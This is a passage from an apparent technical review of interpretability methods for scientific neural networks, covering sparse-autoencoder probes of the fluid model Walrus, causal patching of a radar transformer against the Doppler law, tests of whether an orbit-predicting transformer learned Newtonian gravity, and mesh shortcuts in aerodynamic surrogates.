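Time causes a similar problem in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026), a study of Walrus. The research group Polymathic AI trained this model, which has 1.3 billion weights, on nineteen kinds of simulation, from plasmas to ordinary fluids. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tested it on a two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. The simulation also tracks a dye carried by the fluid. They gave Walrus six correct frames at a time and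 recorded 2,816 activations at each location from the middle block of 40. Their SAE turned these into 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time.

Researchers looked for features related to enstrophy by summing each feature's activation over the whole flow at every time step, then calculating the rank correlation between that sum and enstrophy over one simulation. The best feature reached a correlation of 0.85. They set a threshold of 0.30, the 99th percentile of the correlations they got after shuffling the enstrophy values 100 times.

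About 10% of the features, or roughly 2,250, passed the test, although a figure caption gives 6%. If no feature were related to enstrophy and the threshold were right, we would expect about 1%, or 225, to pass. So either many features carry some information about enstrophy or the threshold is too low. Either way, passing the test does little to identify the features that matter, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy is not a very distinguishing measure.

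The physics of this flow suggests why so many passed. In a two-dimensional flow with no outside forcing,

rate of change of enstrophy = −2 × viscosity × palinstrophy

Palinstrophy cannot be negative, so enstrophy can only fall over time. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so within one simulation a feature's rank correlation with enstrophy is the same as its rank correlation with time, with the sign flipped, apart from numerical error. A feature that tracks the fading contrast of the dye would pass this test as easily as one that measures vorticity.

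Across all the simulations, the best correlation was 0.88. If this comes from pooling the runs, it is somewhat better evidence, because different runs can have different enstrophy at the same time step. But a feature that follows the number or sharpness of the sliding layers could also produce this correlation.

The rate of change is a harder target because palinstrophy can rise as vortices draw the fluid into thin filaments and fall as these fade. The best feature for this target reached only 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48. The thresholds are puzzling because shuffled rank correlations depend on the number of time steps, not the sizes of the values, so both targets should have had nearly the same threshold. If 0.48 is also right for enstrophy, its best feature still passes easily, but fewer of the others would.

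Shuffling is too lenient a test for smooth time series in general. Yuan and Shou (2024) explain that it destroys the resemblance between neighbouring time steps (*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*). Two unrelated smooth series often rise or fall together for long stretches, but a shuffled series is jagged and rarely follows a smooth one. With 100 independent values in each series, chance produces a correlation above 0.23 only 1% of the time. If each value instead keeps 90% of the previous value's departure from the average, the 100 steps are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and the 1% threshold rises to about 0.7.

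When many runs are available, a better control is to compare each feature with the enstrophy of its own run and with that of other runs. A feature that only tracks elapsed time will match both about equally well. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* gives 20 as an example of enough runs, provided they are independent and do not differ systematically. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained their SAE on 112 runs, but these had different viscosities, so the comparison should use runs with similar settings. Yuan and Shou also offer a test for a single pair of series that shifts one of them in time instead of shuffling it. Its guarantee holds only if the statistics of at least one series stay the same over time, which is doubtful in a decaying flow.

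### Features that recur and then vanish

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where the leading features were active in three simulations. At time step 15, the maps for two of the simulations were very similar. In both, one feature was active in alternate columns of fluid and another was active in the columns in between. This similarity disappeared at later steps. The third simulation showed no clear patterns, even for its own top features.

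The early agreement may show only that Walrus responds to straight columns, since the flows at step 15 still resemble their starting states. The later disagreement doesn't show that Walrus stopped representing vorticity, because other features or another layer may carry the information once the columns have rolled up. The disagreement could also come from the SAE, since a second SAE trained on the same activations can divide them quite differently. In Patil and colleagues' study, only about 1.5% of features had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start. A linear probe fitted to all 2,816 activations could help, as it might predict enstrophy well in new runs even if no single feature keeps tracking it.

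The dye can be used for another test. It moves with the fluid but exerts no force on it, so two runs with the same viscosity and starting velocities have identical enstrophy even if the dye spreads at different rates. A probe that reads enstrophy should give the same values for both runs, while one that relies on the dye should give different values.

Errors in Walrus's predictions also complicate the analysis. In the reference simulation, a single predicted step looked correct but had too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much above 15. The wavenumber is the number of waves that fit across the flow, so Walrus produced too much fine structure. In other cases, its predictions were too diffuse. These errors can affect enstrophy more than energy, because enstrophy weights energy by the square of the wavenumber. Extra energy at wavenumber 40 adds sixteen times as much enstrophy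 as the same amount at wavenumber 10. A probe should therefore be compared with the enstrophy of both Walrus's own prediction and the true flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for links between the output errors and the SAE features, but the relationship remained unclear.

### Decoding a forecast after each block

The decoder, the last part of a weather model, already provides a way to read activations because it turns them into maps of temperature, pressure and wind. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* to see what GraphCast, Aurora and a coarser-resolution model called ArchesWeather would forecast if they stopped after each processing block.

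Sending the intermediate activations straight to the decoder gives poor maps, because the same information can take a different form at each depth. Beylich and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each depth:

final activations ≈ W·(activations after this block) + b

The matrix W and offset b are the same at every location. For Aurora and ArchesWeather, which change resolution along the way, the method chains several translators.

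With no processing blocks, GraphCast's encoder and decoder reduced the squared error for most variables to between 30% and 70% of the error from a no-change forecast. Almost every additional block in the three models lowered the error further. The early blocks mainly adjusted large weather patterns, and the later ones added finer detail.

Beylich and colleagues also tested geostrophic balance, the relation between wind and pressure. They divided the average strength of the wind's unbalanced part by that of its balanced part, separately for patterns larger and smaller than about 1,000 kilometres. For the large patterns, GraphCast and Aurora had ratios of 0.2 or less from the earliest blocks, while ArchesWeather started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in its final stage. For the smaller patterns, the ratio fell by about 30% during processing in all three models. They conclude that large-scale balance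 is intrinsic to the forecast rather than a correction made late in processing.

Part of that early balance may come from the input. GraphCast and ArchesWeather predict a change and add it to the current weather, which is already close to balance. GraphCast predicts changes over six hours, which are small compared with the current weather, so its forecast could look balanced even if the predicted change was not. ArchesWeather predicts changes over 24 hours, which may be why its early forecasts are less balanced.

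Aurora predicts the whole state directly, but its translators could still contribute to the balance. They learn from the final activations of ordinary forecasts, and when the early activations contain little information, the best translation is close to an average. Because the geostrophic formula is linear, an average of balanced states is also balanced. Measuring the balance of the predicted change alone would test the first explanation, and repeating the procedure with random weights in the processing blocks would test the second. Neither explanation accounts for the smaller patterns becoming more balanced from block to block, which is better evidence that the blocks themselves bring wind and pressure into agreement.

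## Testing whether the network uses the quantities it encodes

A network's predictions may not depend on a quantity that we can read from its activations. To test whether they do, we change the activations that encode the quantity, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the change in the output with the change the law predicts.

Suppose a network predicts the largest stretch of a spring, √(2E/k), and one of its hidden units encodes the energy E. With k = 1, a state of energy 0.5 has a largest stretch of 1, and a state of energy 2 has a largest stretch of 2. We run the network on the first state but replace the unit's value with its value from the second. If the prediction moves from 1 to 2, the network uses the unit as the law requires. If it stays at 1, the prediction doesn't depend on the unit. A prediction of 1.4 would mean that the network uses the unit, but that some of the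 information about energy passes through other units or that the network has the wrong formula.

Ablation, which sets a unit or feature to zero or to its usual value, is a weaker test. It can show that the output depends on the unit, but not that the unit encodes energy, because ablating any useful unit would change the output.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested whether a transformer used a particular method to predict a spring's motion by applying two correlational and two causal criteria to the method's intermediate quantities. They concluded that their transformers multiply the state by a matrix, as in the exact spring step given earlier.

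### Overwriting energy in a trained network

Liao and Cao tested whether their pendulum network used the energy it encoded, and found that it did not. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the activations. For many pairs of states, they replaced the first state's component along this direction with the second state's, then ran the rest of the network for one step. They correlated the resulting change in the output with the difference in energy between the two states. The correlation would be close to 1 if the output followed the swapped value.

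For the pendulum, the correlation was −0.01, although the probe's R² was 1.00. In Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million weights, a probe predicted kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but the correlation was only 0.06. Liao and Cao also trained new output layers on the same activations to predict energy or a related quantity, and the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.85. This confirms that the edit changes the encoded energy. It doesn't show that the original networks use energy, because the new layers were trained to read it.

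A correlation near zero can also be a false negative, because networks often store several copies of a quantity and overwriting one leaves the others intact. In networks trained to output an energy-related quantity, the correlation fell from 0.70 with 16 hidden units to 0.19 with 64, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. For the pendulum, Liao and Cao partly addressed this problem by swapping up to 16 directions at once, which still had no more effect than random swaps.

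Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when averaged. More energy makes a pendulum swinging left move faster to the left, and one swinging right move faster to the right. If the measured output is angular velocity, these changes average to zero even in a network that uses energy. We should therefore also report the average absolute change.

False positives arise when the quantity is a weighted sum of the outputs. Total momentum, for example, is a weighted sum of velocities, which the network has to predict. Overwriting the activation direction that encodes momentum therefore changes the predicted velocities even if no part of the network computes momentum.

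A probe's score is also a poor guide to where to intervene. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports adding noise to each of the 30 blocks of a video generator in turn. Noise had the largest effect around blocks 3 to 5, but probes recovered physical information best at intermediate depth. Part of this difference is expected, because noise in an early block passes through all the later ones.

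### Comparing a radar network with the Doppler law

In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues test one law in much more detail. The law, f = 2v/λ, gives the Doppler shift f of a radar echo from something moving towards the radar at speed v, where λ is the radar's wavelength. The radar in their experiment has a wavelength of about 5.2 centimetres, so walking towards it at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by about 39 hertz. Cameras recorded the positions of 53 reflective markers on a man walking around a laboratory, while the radar recorded the echo from his body. A transformer with 3.2 million weights takes about one second of marker positions, but no velocities, and predicts the radar spectrum, which gives the power of the echo at each Doppler frequency.

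The law relates velocity to frequency, but the network turns positions into a spectrum, so the comparison needs two conversions, which Chen and colleagues call bridges. The input bridge computes each marker's distance r from the radar and then its radial velocity, the speed at which this distance changes:

v = [r(t+Δt) − r(t−Δt)] / 2Δt

The output bridge reduces the predicted spectrum to its centroid, the average frequency weighted by power. For example, three units of power at 40 hertz and one at 80 have a centroid of 50 hertz. Chen and colleagues get a comparable number from the law by computing a Doppler frequency for every marker and averaging them, giving more weight to parts of the body with a larger surface.

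They then multiplied the part of each marker's recorded movement that points towards or away from the radar by a factor α, and left the sideways part unchanged. With α = 0.5 the man approaches at half speed, and a negative α reverses his direction. The fastest body speed in the training data was 2.24 metres per second, so they kept α between about −1.16 and 1.16 (2.6/2.24) to stay within the radar's limit of 2.6 metres per second.

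According to the law, multiplying the radial velocity by α multiplies the frequency by α. The network's response m(α) is the slope of the best line through zero that relates the new centroids to the original ones. The consistency score is

1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σ(α − average α)²

where α stands for the slope that the law gives. A perfect response scores 1, and the transformer scored 0.988.

This score tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity, but not whether the constant is 2/λ. It compares the network's new centroids with its own original ones, so a network that had learned f = 3v/λ would also score 1. A network can also score fairly well when its predictions are useless. In an earlier study of the same data, *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) included a network with one hidden layer. It scored 0.65 on a similar measure, although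 its centroids had a correlation of only 0.01 with those from the law. They suggest that this network was nearly linear, so scaling the motion scaled its output by roughly the same factor. The transformer's centroids had a correlation of 0.945 with the law's, which makes its high score more convincing.

### Which components carry the response

The transformer has a spatial part, which combines information from different markers, and a temporal part, which combines information from different moments. Each part has eight attention heads and a small feedforward network, making 18 components in total. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of activation patching to look for a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for the network's agreement with the law.

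In the sufficiency test, the network runs on the original motion, but the circuit's components receive their activations from a run on the scaled motion. If the circuit is sufficient, the centroid should change as it does when the whole network runs on the scaled motion. In the necessity test, every component outside the circuit receives its activations from the scaled run instead. If the circuit is necessary, the centroid should hardly change.

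The table shows how far the consistency score fell from 0.988. In the controls, the patched activations come from a scaled run on a different stretch of walking.

| Components in circuit | Sufficiency test | Sufficiency control | Necessity test | Necessity control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

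The falls can exceed 1 because the score has no lower limit. If the values of α are spread evenly between −1.16 and 1.16, a network that ignored the scaling would score about −2.2, a fall of 3.2. Blocking the nine-component circuit therefore removes nearly all of the response. The necessity control for this circuit produces a fall almost as large, as we would expect if the other nine components have little effect on the centroid whatever activations they receive.

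The nine-component circuit recovers 91% of the score with half the components. Seven of the nine are in the temporal part. Because the score depends on squared errors, 91% overstates how close the circuit comes to the whole network's accuracy, and the typical error in its slopes is about three times as large. The search also chose components only for their performance on the sufficiency test, and the controls change the source of the activations but not the choice of components. Testing other sets of nine would show how unusual this set's performance is.

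The network also hardly uses the information it encodes in the other nine components. A linear probe reads the markers' radial velocities from these components with an R² of 0.35, yet they barely respond to the scaling. Inside the circuit, no single attention head gives an R² above 0.213, but the heads together give 0.761. The temporal feedforward network gives 0.556, which falls to 0.0004 when Chen and colleagues replace the output of temporal attention with its average. Velocity therefore becomes readable only after the network has combined information from different moments.

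Chen and colleagues also separated two parts of each head's computation. The attention pattern determines which moments the head draws on, and the values are the information it takes from them. Patching only the patterns of the circuit's heads lowered the score by 0.35, while patching only the values lowered it by 1.31. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest way to compute a velocity, subtracting an early position from a late one with fixed weights, because the values would then carry the change in speed. They suggest that the network compares moments further apart when the motion is slow. One head attends mostly to the earliest frames and another to the latest, but a direct test would measure whether the gap between the chosen frames shrinks as the man walks faster.

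### How far the circuit follows the law

A radar measures only motion towards or away from it, so sideways movement should leave the Doppler frequency unchanged. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all radial movement and scaled the sideways movement. The whole network, the circuit and the remaining components responded only slightly. This is weak evidence about the remaining components, because they hardly respond to radial motion either. When the body was still, the whole network correctly predicted no Doppler shift. The circuit's prediction was slightly off, and that of the remaining components was far off.

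With radial scaling, the whole network follows the law closely for factors from −1.16 to 1.16. The circuit follows it best between 0 and 1, where the man slows down without changing direction, and departs from it sooner for negative factors. Chen and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit may handle the reversal of direction. The 91% figure is an average over the tested range, so it does not show this difference.

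Even for the whole network, Chen and colleagues found in the earlier study that reversing the motion changed the sign of the transformer's centroid in only about 70% of time windows. The slope can still be nearly correct because it weights each window by the square of its original centroid, so windows with little radial motion hardly affect it. Anyone who needs the direction of slow movements should therefore check the sign separately.

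### Does a concentrated effect show a physical role?

Patil and colleagues removed SAE features, one at a time, from the PINNs in which they had found features resembling physical quantities. The six problems cover five equations, one at two speeds. After each removal, the researchers measured the smallest fraction of the space-time domain that contained 80% of the change in the output. For comparison, they also removed principal components, independent components (combinations of activations chosen to be as statistically independent as possible) and features from a sparse linear dictionary, which resembles an SAE but allows negative activations.

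| Problem | SAE feature | Principal component | Independent component | Sparse linear dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.165 | 0.700 | 0.587 | 0.278 |
| Burgers (a steepening wave) | 0.374 | 0.585 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 0.476 | 0.576 | 0.622 | 0.412 |
| Pattern moving at speed 1 | 0.366 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.423 |
| Pattern moving at speed 30 | 0.373 | 0.745 | 0.653 | 0.292 |
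| Schrödinger | 0.179 | 0.406 | 0.538 | 0.312 |

The effects of SAE features were 1.2 to 4.2 times as concentrated as those of principal components and 1.3 to 3.6 times as concentrated as those of independent components. Patil and colleagues interpret the match between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it as mechanistic evidence.

However, the match follows from the design of the experiment. The features come from the last hidden layer, and the network's output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Removing a feature with activation z and direction d therefore changes the output by

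Δu = z × (w·d)

where w contains the output weights. Since w·d is the same everywhere, a map of the effect is just a map of the feature's activity multiplied by a constant. SAE training pushes most activations towards zero, whereas principal components are nonzero almost everywhere. SAE features would therefore tend to have more concentrated effects even if they had no physical meaning.

The other comparisons support this explanation. The sparse linear dictionary had more concentrated effects than the SAE on three of the six problems. Patil and colleagues also removed SAE features with similar average activity that were not chosen for a physical match. By the paper's definition, these features had more concentrated effects than the physically matched ones on four problems. Patil and colleagues interpret the sign of the difference the opposite way in the text, but the difference averages only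 0.03 of the domain either way. Spatial concentration is therefore poor evidence of a physical role. Many physical quantities also affect the whole domain, so features that encode them should not have concentrated effects.

The law gives a better test. For the pattern moving at speed 30, the correct solution is a sine wave in x − 30t, the coordinate with which one feature had the correlation of 0.951. A feature proportional to x − 30t in the last hidden layer can only add a straight ramp to the output, because the network applies no nonlinear function after that layer. Even a perfect correlation with this coordinate would therefore not mean that the layer uses it as the solution requires.

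### Assigning mass and damping to layers

*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, released in October 2026, that assigns physical quantities to whole layers. The tool starts with a graph of which quantities depend on which, such as acceleration on mass. It increases the weights of one layer at a time by a small random percentage and measures the change in something observable, such as the amplitude of an oscillation. It assigns the quantity to the layer that produces the largest relative change. If the law predicts a direction for the change, the tool also checks whether the observed change has that direction.

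One test used a PINN with 2,209 weights for a damped oscillator:

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

Here the mass m is 1, the damping c is 4 and the stiffness k is 400. The tool most often assigned mass and damping to the same layer, each in 10 of 21 repetitions. The network probably could not have a separate representation of mass, because it learned the motion of one oscillator whose mass never changed, and doubling m, c and k together would leave that motion the same.

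The other test used a PINN with 3,021 weights for the Burgers equation, which describes a wave that steepens while viscosity smooths it. The tool assigned viscosity to the same layer in 69 of 100 repetitions, but changing that layer usually moved the output in the wrong direction. Patkhedkar and colleagues rightly conclude that a strong response does not show that a layer corresponds to a physical quantity. The direction check is therefore the most useful part of the tool.

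The assignments also depended on which times the tool examined. The network had trained on times from 0 to 1. When the tool considered only times from 0.5 to 0.8, just two of the seven quantities kept their layer, and from 1 to 2 only one did. Patkhedkar and colleagues describe this as internal reorganisation, but the network's weights stayed the same and only the inputs changed. They also tested just one trained network for each equation, and a second network might give a different map.

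### Removing features from a weather model

A feature can be important to a forecast without corresponding to anything in the atmosphere. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the sparse autoencoder from MacMillan and Ouellette to remove features from GraphCast. One feature is active at the same points of the model's internal mesh whatever the weather. Removing it increased the global two-day forecast error in the height of the 500-hectopascal level by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature linked to vorticity hardly changed this error, although it strongly affected individual storms. Ranking features by how much their removal increases global error would therefore put the mesh feature first.

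For seven tropical cyclones, Gu and Last reduced the network's features linked to convection and low-level rotation to their normal storm-free activity. The median storm deepened by 2.5 hectopascals less when the convection features were reduced and by 3.0 hectopascals less when the rotation features were reduced. Applying the same treatment to features that are active equally often around the world had a median effect below 0.1 hectopascals. This control is easy to pass, because a feature that is barely active near the storm leaves almost nothing to remove. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction avoids this problem but may produce activations that the network never has in normal use.

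MacMillan and Ouellette had shown that turning a hurricane feature up strengthens the forecast storm and turning it down weakens it. Gu and Last tried to use such changes to correct GraphCast's tendency to make cyclones too weak. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51% when they chose the best amount of amplification for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the amount using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unmodified forecast. The experiments show that these features influence storm strength in the expected direction. But the features have no physical units, so physics gives no exact response to compare with, whereas the Doppler law does.

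### Activations that no real state produces

Overwriting a pendulum's encoded energy while leaving its encoded position and velocity unchanged creates a combination that no real pendulum can have. The law then gives no correct next state, and we may learn little from the network's response about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily an intervention can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. They found activations outside the normal range with three common intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders. This is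 harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that the network does not use on real inputs, and that pathway may produce exactly the output the researcher expected.

The sufficiency test in *LAWFUL* has this weakness, because half the components receive activations from the scaled motion and half from the original. Measuring how far the mixed activations lie from those of normal runs would show how serious the weakness is. Another safeguard is to make the change in a simulator first. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) changes an object's velocity this way and patches the corresponding edit into a recurrent network's hidden state. The network then continues its prediction without further observations, and the simulator provides the exact motion that should follow.

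A circuit also depends on the alterations used to find it. Every alteration in the radial test scaled the speed of the whole body by the same factor. If only the arms moved faster, the network would have to distinguish them from the torso, which might involve more of its spatial components. The centroid does not measure the shape of the spectrum, so a different circuit could control how widely the frequencies spread.

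The Doppler law is an easy case because it is linear, so even the simple network scored 0.65. Air resistance at high speed would be a harder test because it grows with the square of velocity. Doubling the speed should quadruple the predicted force, and a nearly linear network would fail.

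## Accurate predictors that had learned something other than the law

The copper surrogate that predicted hardening from total strain was an invented example, but trained networks can also predict accurately using a rule that differs from the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a transformer with 109 million weights that predicts planetary orbits. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse.

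The network received the bodies' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Each coordinate axis ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so the network worked with bin numbers much as a language model works with words. The training set contained 20 billion entries, or tokens.

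On new solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach on this task because planets move little between observations. Predicting that each planet stays where it is would already explain about 99.8% of the variation in its position along the orbit. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than this baseline's one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

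### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many rules fit the data. In Newtonian mechanics, six numbers describe the state of a planet and its star: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. If the transformer represents orbits by this state, it should easily learn any new quantity that is a simple function of the state. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps.

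1. Choose a random weighted sum of the six numbers and compute it for one moment in each of 100 orbits.
2. Train a copy of the network to predict this sum from the positions.
3. Repeat with new sums until there are 100 separately trained copies.
4. Run every copy on the same new orbits, and measure how far apart its predictions are for each pair of orbits.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions, and compare the results.

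Two moments with nearly the same state have nearly the same value for each of these sums, so the oracle makes similar predictions for them. A network that works from the state should do the same, but the transformer often made different predictions for orbits with very similar states. It also made similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction does not require the full state. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The networks had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost some other information about the board.

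The orbit result is less conclusive because the probe uses sums of positions and velocities. A network could represent an orbit by the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. Together with the star's mass, these numbers determine the position and velocity, but through a nonlinear formula that would be hard to learn from 100 examples. Such a network could do badly on the probe even though it had the necessary information.

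### The force test

Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on Newton's law of gravitation itself. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

They trained the network further on the eight planets of our Solar System, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to five samples of 1,000 predictions, calling each sample a galaxy. The table gives the formulas, each up to a constant factor.

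| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from the same trained network and the same test set, so the network applied one function throughout. The formulas probably differ because none describes that function well. Those for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 always give values between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses, while the true forces in such systems can differ by a factor of more than a billion.

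As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave an oracle the true state, and it predicted the force from the two training examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions for all five samples, which confirms that the search can find the law when the predictions are accurate. It doesn't show that a network could learn the force from positions, because the oracle also received the masses.

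A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, but the force is proportional to that mass, so a network can't infer the force's strength from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the correct force at two moments in every test system. In principle, this fixes the product m₁m₂ and leaves only the dependence on distance to learn. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where it should be possible to infer both masses from the motion. That network's force formula, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong.

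The training loss, the squared error of the raw force, may also have contributed to the strange formulas. The strongest forces dominated it, and large relative errors in the weak ones hardly counted. The Solar System test avoided this by scaling each planet's largest force to 1, and the transformer failed that test too. So it seems safe to conclude that the transformer did not readily apply Newton's law to new tasks. The tests do not show what rule it used to predict orbits.

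### A network that learned ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) trace part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training, so nothing marks neighbouring bins as close together. They fitted a linear probe to these lists in Vafa and colleagues' trained network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

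Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of the bins can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute gravity. But this network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had some usable information about where the bins are. That information could be encoded nonlinearly, as they acknowledge, or form in later layers.

Their experiments with simple waves support the idea that many bins make a linear map harder to learn. With V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained share of the map followed

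1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped much less at the largest training sizes.

A network that uses the coordinates directly doesn't need to learn a map, but small errors build up quickly in a rollout. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins at every training size. The orbits were simpler than in the original study, with one planet and a star of fixed mass.

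They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Two are enough for Newton's method. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass, then for a short time step Δt

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_before − Δt²·GM·**r**_now/r³

The last term is the effect of gravity. With a longer context, a network could instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as in Johannes Kepler's description of planetary motion. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse: the lengths of its two half-axes, a and b, and a vector giving its orientation and elongation.

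| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made better predictions. Two nearby positions give an unreliable estimate of velocity, because at the time step of 0.2 used here, an error of 0.01 in one position changes the estimate by 0.05. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out many such errors.

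Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Kepler's description is also true of the data, since every orbit in the training set is an ellipse with the star at one focus. The ellipse parameters even determine two quantities that Newton's laws conserve. In units where GM = 1, a planet of unit mass has

energy = −1/(2a)

angular momentum = b/√a

The more accurate network would seem to have learned less physics if judged by the force test alone, but it encodes both conserved quantities almost perfectly. A network that fails a test for one law may therefore still have learned another. Whether the ellipse rule counts as a shortcut depends on the intended use, because the rule is correct for one planet and one star but fails if a second star pulls the planet off its ellipse.

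The evidence for both labels comes from probes, so it shows what the networks encode but not what they use. It is also weaker for the Newtonian network than an R² of 0.999 suggests. The step formula can be rearranged to show that each force component is approximately a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. If a layer contains all three positions, a linear probe can recover the force components whether or not the network computes a force. For the Keplerian network, a causal test would overwrite the encoded length of the ellipse and check whether the prediction moves to the new ellipse.

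A sudden push on the planet would help distinguish the two rules without examining the network's internals. The Keplerian network's context would still consist mostly of positions from the old orbit, so it should make large errors at first. The Newtonian network should recover once it has two positions from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

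Vafa and colleagues' results also do not show that the original transformer had learned ellipses, because they examined only its representation of the bins. Repeating the inductive bias probe with ellipse parameters in place of positions and velocities would test this. They acknowledge that the probe can test only a description that the researcher specifies in advance.

### Taking clues from the solver's mesh

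An aerodynamic surrogate predicts the air's velocity and pressure around a car body. Some surrogates take the solver's mesh as input along with the car's shape. Solvers place more mesh points where they need finer detail, such as near the body and in its wake, so the spacing of the points hints at where the flow changes quickly. With adaptive meshing, the solver adds points during the simulation, so the finished mesh contains information about the flow that the surrogate is supposed to predict.

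Held-out cars come with the same kind of mesh, so ordinary testing can't reveal whether a network depends on this clue. In *SMART*, Hagnberger and Niepert (2026) replaced the mesh with surface points from the car's design file and evenly spread points in the surrounding air. In another test, they used the solver's mesh but asked for predictions only at the rear of the car. The table gives the error in air velocity as a percentage of the velocity's overall size.

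| Network | Uses the solver's mesh as input | Solver's mesh | Replacement mesh | Rear of the car only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, mesh-dependent | Yes | 6.57 | 141 | 33.7 |
| GNOT | Yes | 7.19 | 46.0 | 22.9 |
| Transolver | Yes | 6.85 | 25.1 | 18.0 |
| AB-UPT, mesh-free | No | 6.42 | 7.35 | 6.27 |
| SMART | No | 6.26 | 5.95 | 5.93 |

The five networks are almost equally accurate on the solver's mesh. On the replacement mesh, the mesh-dependent AB-UPT does worse than predicting zero velocity everywhere, which would give an error of 100%. The rear-only test is just as informative, because the air behind a car does not depend on which points an engineer queries. The mesh-free networks have about the same error behind the car as elsewhere, so that region is not simply harder to predict.

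Hagnberger and Niepert conclude that the first three networks rely heavily on the mesh. This fits the definition of a shortcut, though they don't use the term, because the rule works only while the mesh matches the flow in the usual way. The networks may use the mesh's density to locate the wake, or an unfamiliar arrangement of points may disrupt their calculations in some other way. To tell these apart, a tester could combine one car's shape with the mesh from another. If the predicted wake followed the mesh instead of the shape, the network would be using the mesh to locate it.

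The mesh was not necessary for accuracy on this dataset. But on a set of aircraft wings with adaptive meshes, the mesh-free AB-UPT had an error of 39.5%, against 16.1% for the mesh-dependent version. We would expect this if those meshes contain useful information about the solution. SMART reached 14.7% without the mesh, so a better design could get that information from the shape of the wing.

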